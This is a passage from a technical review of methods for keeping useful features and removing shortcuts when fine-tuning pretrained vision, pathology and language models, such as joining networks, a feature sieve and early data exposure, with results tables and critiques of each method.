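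Kumar and colleagues expected the problem to grow as pretraining improved. The 2024 finding that a transformer pretrained on two billion captioned images lost robustness in fine-tuning agrees with this, but it concerns the damage, not the remedy. This mechanism should matter less for models that need no new last layer, such as CLIP, which can start from a classifier built from its own captions, and language models fine-tuned on text, which keep their pretrained output layer. These models can still lose features in other ways.

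### Joining several networks

Training the last layer first protects only features that pretraining has already learned. To obtain more features, Zhang and Bottou (2022) trained the same network several times on the same data with different random seeds and concatenated the resulting representations, as described in *Learning useful representations for shifting tasks and distributions*. The separate networks did about equally well on the original task. On new tasks, the concatenated representation did much better than a single network of the same total size.

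Yang and colleagues give results for networks pretrained on ImageNet and adapted with linear probes. The iNaturalist task is to identify species in photographs.

| Pretraining | Parameters | ImageNet | iNaturalist | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One wide network | 94 million | 77.6% | 37.3% | 72.7% |
| Four networks, joined | 94 million | 78.2% | 46.6% | 78.2% |
| One network, 450,000 steps | 23.5 million | 78.4% | 33.7% | 71.0% |
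| Four networks, 100,000 steps each, joined | 94 million | 78.3% | 42.9% | 76.8% |

Joining raised accuracy on iNaturalist by 9.2 points in both comparisons. The first holds the number of parameters constant. The second, the researchers' own experiment, holds the number of training steps roughly constant, and they say the gain requires no extra pretraining compute. That is true, but Bob has to run four networks on every image for as long as he uses the model.

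The second comparison also changes how long each network trains. It includes no single network stopped after 100,000 steps, so some of the gain could come from shorter training. The probe on the joined networks also receives four times as many numbers as the probe on a single network. All these results come from linear probes. Kornblith and colleagues found that full fine-tuning removed nearly all the differences caused by the choice of loss, and fine-tuning might shrink this gain too.

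Still, a large gain on new tasks with almost none on ImageNet is good evidence that different training runs keep different features. Joining networks helps when the features kept vary by chance from run to run, but not when every run relies on the same easy feature. Shah and colleagues found that combining networks did not reduce their reliance on such a feature.

### Erasing the easy feature

For that second case, Tiwari and Shenoy (2023), in *Overcoming Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks using a Feature Sieve*, proposed removing easy features while the network trains. They attach a small auxiliary classifier to one of the network's intermediate layers and alternate between two steps:

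1. The main network trains as usual. The auxiliary classifier learns to predict the label from the intermediate layer, without affecting the main network.
2. At regular intervals, the method freezes the auxiliary classifier and adjusts the layers before it, pushing the classifier towards giving every class the same probability.

Easy features tend to appear in early layers, so the second step mostly erases those, and the later layers have to use other features. On images that combined a digit with a car or truck, the sieve made the digit harder to decode from the higher layers and the vehicle easier to decode. This supports the gradient starvation account, since the network could learn more about the vehicle once it could no longer rely on the digit alone.

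On photographs, Tiwari and Shenoy report accuracy gains of 3.2% in recognising human actions against unfamiliar backgrounds and about 11% on ImageNet-A, a collection of images that ImageNet models misclassify. Both figures are percentages of the baseline accuracy, not percentage points.

The sieve can be trained without knowing the shortcut, but the researchers used validation data to choose where to attach the auxiliary classifier and how strongly to erase. For celebrity hair colour, they chose these settings by accuracy averaged over combinations of hair colour and gender, which requires gender labels. In one of their two tests on human actions, they used a fifth of the test images as validation data. The ImageNet-A result is more convincing evidence that the method works without knowledge of the shortcut, because its validation set contained no images that broke the shortcut.

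Tiwari and Shenoy note that a simple feature may also be the best one, in which case erasing it would do harm that would show up only in validation error. But if a shortcut still works in the validation set, validation error can make erasing it look like a mistake even when it isn't.

### Repeating the hard examples

Another approach changes how often each example appears in training, without changing the network. Gangavarapu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization*, reason that an example is easy when at least one easy feature predicts it, so repeating the other examples should strengthen the signal for harder features.

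The researchers trained a small language model with 70 million parameters for a third of a pass through the data and recorded its loss on every example at five points. They used a clustering method to split the examples into two groups, then repeated the examples in the group with higher losses, about 38% of the data. They tested this by fine-tuning pretrained models with 0.6 to 2.7 billion parameters on 262,000 maths problems, so it is not yet a test of changing the pretraining data.

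Accuracy rose for every model, by up to 18% in relative terms. Repeating the same number of random examples did not raise accuracy, and repeating easy ones lowered it, so the extra training steps do not explain the improvement. But the scores don't show which features changed. A problem may have a high loss because it needs a complex feature or because its answer is wrong, and repeating a wrong answer would train the model on noise.

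The idea came from a theorem about sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that took over six times as long as ordinary training in their test. They prove that it makes a simplified transformer learn features of different strengths at more even speeds. But the predicted effect can be tiny, so the case for repeating hard examples rests on the experiments. If one feature is four times as strong as another and the weights start small, as the theorem requires, their formulas can give a learning-time ratio of 16.10 for ordinary training and 16.07 for sharpness-aware minimisation.

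### Showing the later data early

A developer who knows which later task matters can prepare for it during pretraining. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) pretrained language models on web text, trained them on a smaller target collection, such as texts about music, and then fine-tuned them on something else, such as chemistry, as a customer might. In some runs they mixed part of the target collection into the web text. For a 135-million-parameter model, they used about 10 billion tokens of web text and between 30 and 300 million tokens about music, so the mixed-in share was at most about 3%.

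In the second stage, every model trained on music until it stopped improving, and all of them reached nearly the same loss. After fine-tuning on chemistry, however, the models that had seen more of the music collection during pretraining were better at predicting texts about music. Early exposure also helped with three other combinations of datasets, and tests on models with a billion parameters gave similar results.

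The models with early exposure had seen more music in total, which could explain the difference, so the researchers ran a second test in which every model saw the music collection once, split between the first two stages. Moving more of it into pretraining gave worse results right after the second stage but better results after the training on chemistry. The timing of the data therefore matters as well as the amount. Splitting the data between the stages suits a developer who cares about both results.

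Feng and colleagues explain this with a two-layer linear network in which some features occur only in the target data. Without early exposure, the weights for these features are still zero when pretraining ends. Later training can't learn these features, as in the earlier example with two zero weights in a row. It can only adjust features that other tasks also use, and the customer's fine-tuning overwrites those adjustments.

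If a share α of the pretraining data comes from the target collection, a feature of strength β behaves like one of strength αβ. A strong feature can therefore pass the threshold for being learned even when α is small. The customer's data do not contain the feature, so fine-tuning does not remove it. An unwanted shortcut can survive fine-tuning in the same way.

Weights in real language models are rarely exactly zero, so "never learned" probably means "learned too slowly to matter". The main evidence from the language models is their losses, which support this explanation only indirectly. In the second stage of training, adding 1% of web text and randomly switching off units brought further gains. At a billion parameters, adding web text did less to preserve the music ability.

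### Retraining pathology models

Most users can't repeat pretraining, but further training might remove an unwanted feature from a finished model. In pathology models, it would have to remove the hospital signature without also removing signs of disease. In July 2026, *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* reported results for ten such models. The fine-tuning uses no disease labels. The paper does not describe the method in enough detail to repeat it, but the developers released two of the resulting models.

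| Average over ten models | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness index (0 to 1) | 0.72 | 0.87 |
| Predicting gene activity (correlation) | 0.398 | 0.411 |
| 63 tasks on whole slides (mixed score) | 54.9 | 56.6 |
| Classifying small patches with a linear probe | 83.2% | 83.3% |

The robustness index rose for all ten models, and rose most for those that started low. Phikon-v2 went from 0.47 to 0.81. Before fine-tuning, its representations of images from five Dutch hospitals clustered partly by hospital and not at all by the presence of tumours. Afterwards they clustered by the presence of tumours and no longer by hospital. The fine-tuning used no images from these five hospitals.

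The paper's headline 43% improvement in performance is based on the sum of each model's ranks on three sets of tests. Small differences can move a model several places in rank, and the underlying gains are modest. On the patch tests, much of the improvement in rank came from greater resistance to deliberately altered images. The main result is that the hospital signature became much weaker with almost no loss of accuracy. The paper acknowledges that the index doesn't show whether the models now do better at a new hospital.

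To find where fine-tuning changed one model, the researchers also matched images of the same tissue from different scanners. After fine-tuning, the model reached a given accuracy about eight layers earlier, and its final score rose from 0.91 to 0.99. The researchers concluded that correcting only the output representation would not be enough. The test shows that earlier layers changed, but not that they had to change. Still, the conclusion fits the results of Carretero and colleagues, who found that correcting each hospital's features afterwards often did more harm than good.

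### Replacing familiar names with letters

A shortcut can also be removed from the input. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training* (Gui and Ji, 2025) applied this to reasoning questions whose answers depend only on their logical structure. A language model may instead answer from its associations with the events in the question, such as smoking and lung cancer.

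The method uses a second language model, GPT-4o-mini, to replace the events in each question with random capital letters. The main model is then fine-tuned on the rewritten questions. New questions are rewritten the same way before the model answers them.

They tested a model with 3 billion parameters on PrOntoQA, a set of logic questions. Some questions kept their familiar content, others had their events swapped so that common sense pointed the wrong way, and a third group used meaningless strings:

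| Fine-tuning on answers only | Familiar | Swapped | Meaningless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 examples, ordinary | 99.8% | 61.5% | 71.3% |
| 100 examples, with letters | 89.0% | 83.8% | 88.8% |
| 90% of the data, ordinary | 100% | 58.0% | 77.3% |
| 90% of the data, with letters | 99.3% | 91.5% | 95.5% |

More ordinary data did not improve performance on the swapped questions, which is expected if the shortcut keeps working in the training data. Gui and Ji state that the letters reduce performance on familiar questions by no more than 3%, but the drop was nearly 11 points with 100 examples and almost disappeared with more data.

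GPT-4o-mini seems to have been able to reason about these questions already, but its associations with familiar names outweighed that ability. Even without fine-tuning, it answered 61.3% of the swapped questions correctly and 78.0% of those with meaningless strings. Removing the familiar names had an effect similar to removing the background behind a waterbird. Pretrained associations were weaker on CLadder, a set of questions about cause and effect. The letters helped on CLadder with 100 examples, when the model also learned from worked reasoning, but barely helped with 90% of the data.

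The method suits tasks in which the names can't affect the right answer. Replacing "aspirin" with a letter would ruin most questions about medicine.

### What the user must know and pay

| Remedy | What the user must know | Main cost | When it is likely to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining the last layer | The groups, in a small held-out set | Very low | The representation lacks the core feature |
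| Training the last layer first | Only the later task | Slightly more than fine-tuning | The pretrained features are poor or contain the shortcut |
| Joining networks | Nothing in advance | Several networks to run on every input | Every network learns the same easy feature |
| Feature sieve | Nothing in training, sometimes the groups for tuning | A new training run and many settings to tune | The easy feature is the core feature, or validation data hide the problem |
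| Repeating hard examples | Nothing in advance | A short run of a small model, plus the repeated examples | Hard examples are mislabelled |
| Early exposure | The later data, before pretraining | Access to pretraining | Nobody foresaw the later task |
| Retraining pathology models | The kind of unwanted variation, such as stain or scanner | Fine-tuning the whole model once | The unwanted variation is of another kind |
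| Replacing names with letters | Which parts of the input are irrelevant | A second model for every question | The names matter to the answer |

Remedies that require little knowledge of the features involved don't let the user control precisely which ones change. Joining networks may add another shortcut along with a useful feature, and repeating hard examples strengthens whatever features those examples share. Spectral decoupling and the feature sieve may need group labels to choose their settings. Curating the fine-tuning data and inoculation prompting are more targeted, but both require someone to name the unwanted feature first.

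Bob could combine some of these remedies by joining several networks, training a new last layer on balanced data, and then fine-tuning everything. The order matters because a new last layer can only use features that the earlier steps supplied, and careless fine-tuning could distort them again.
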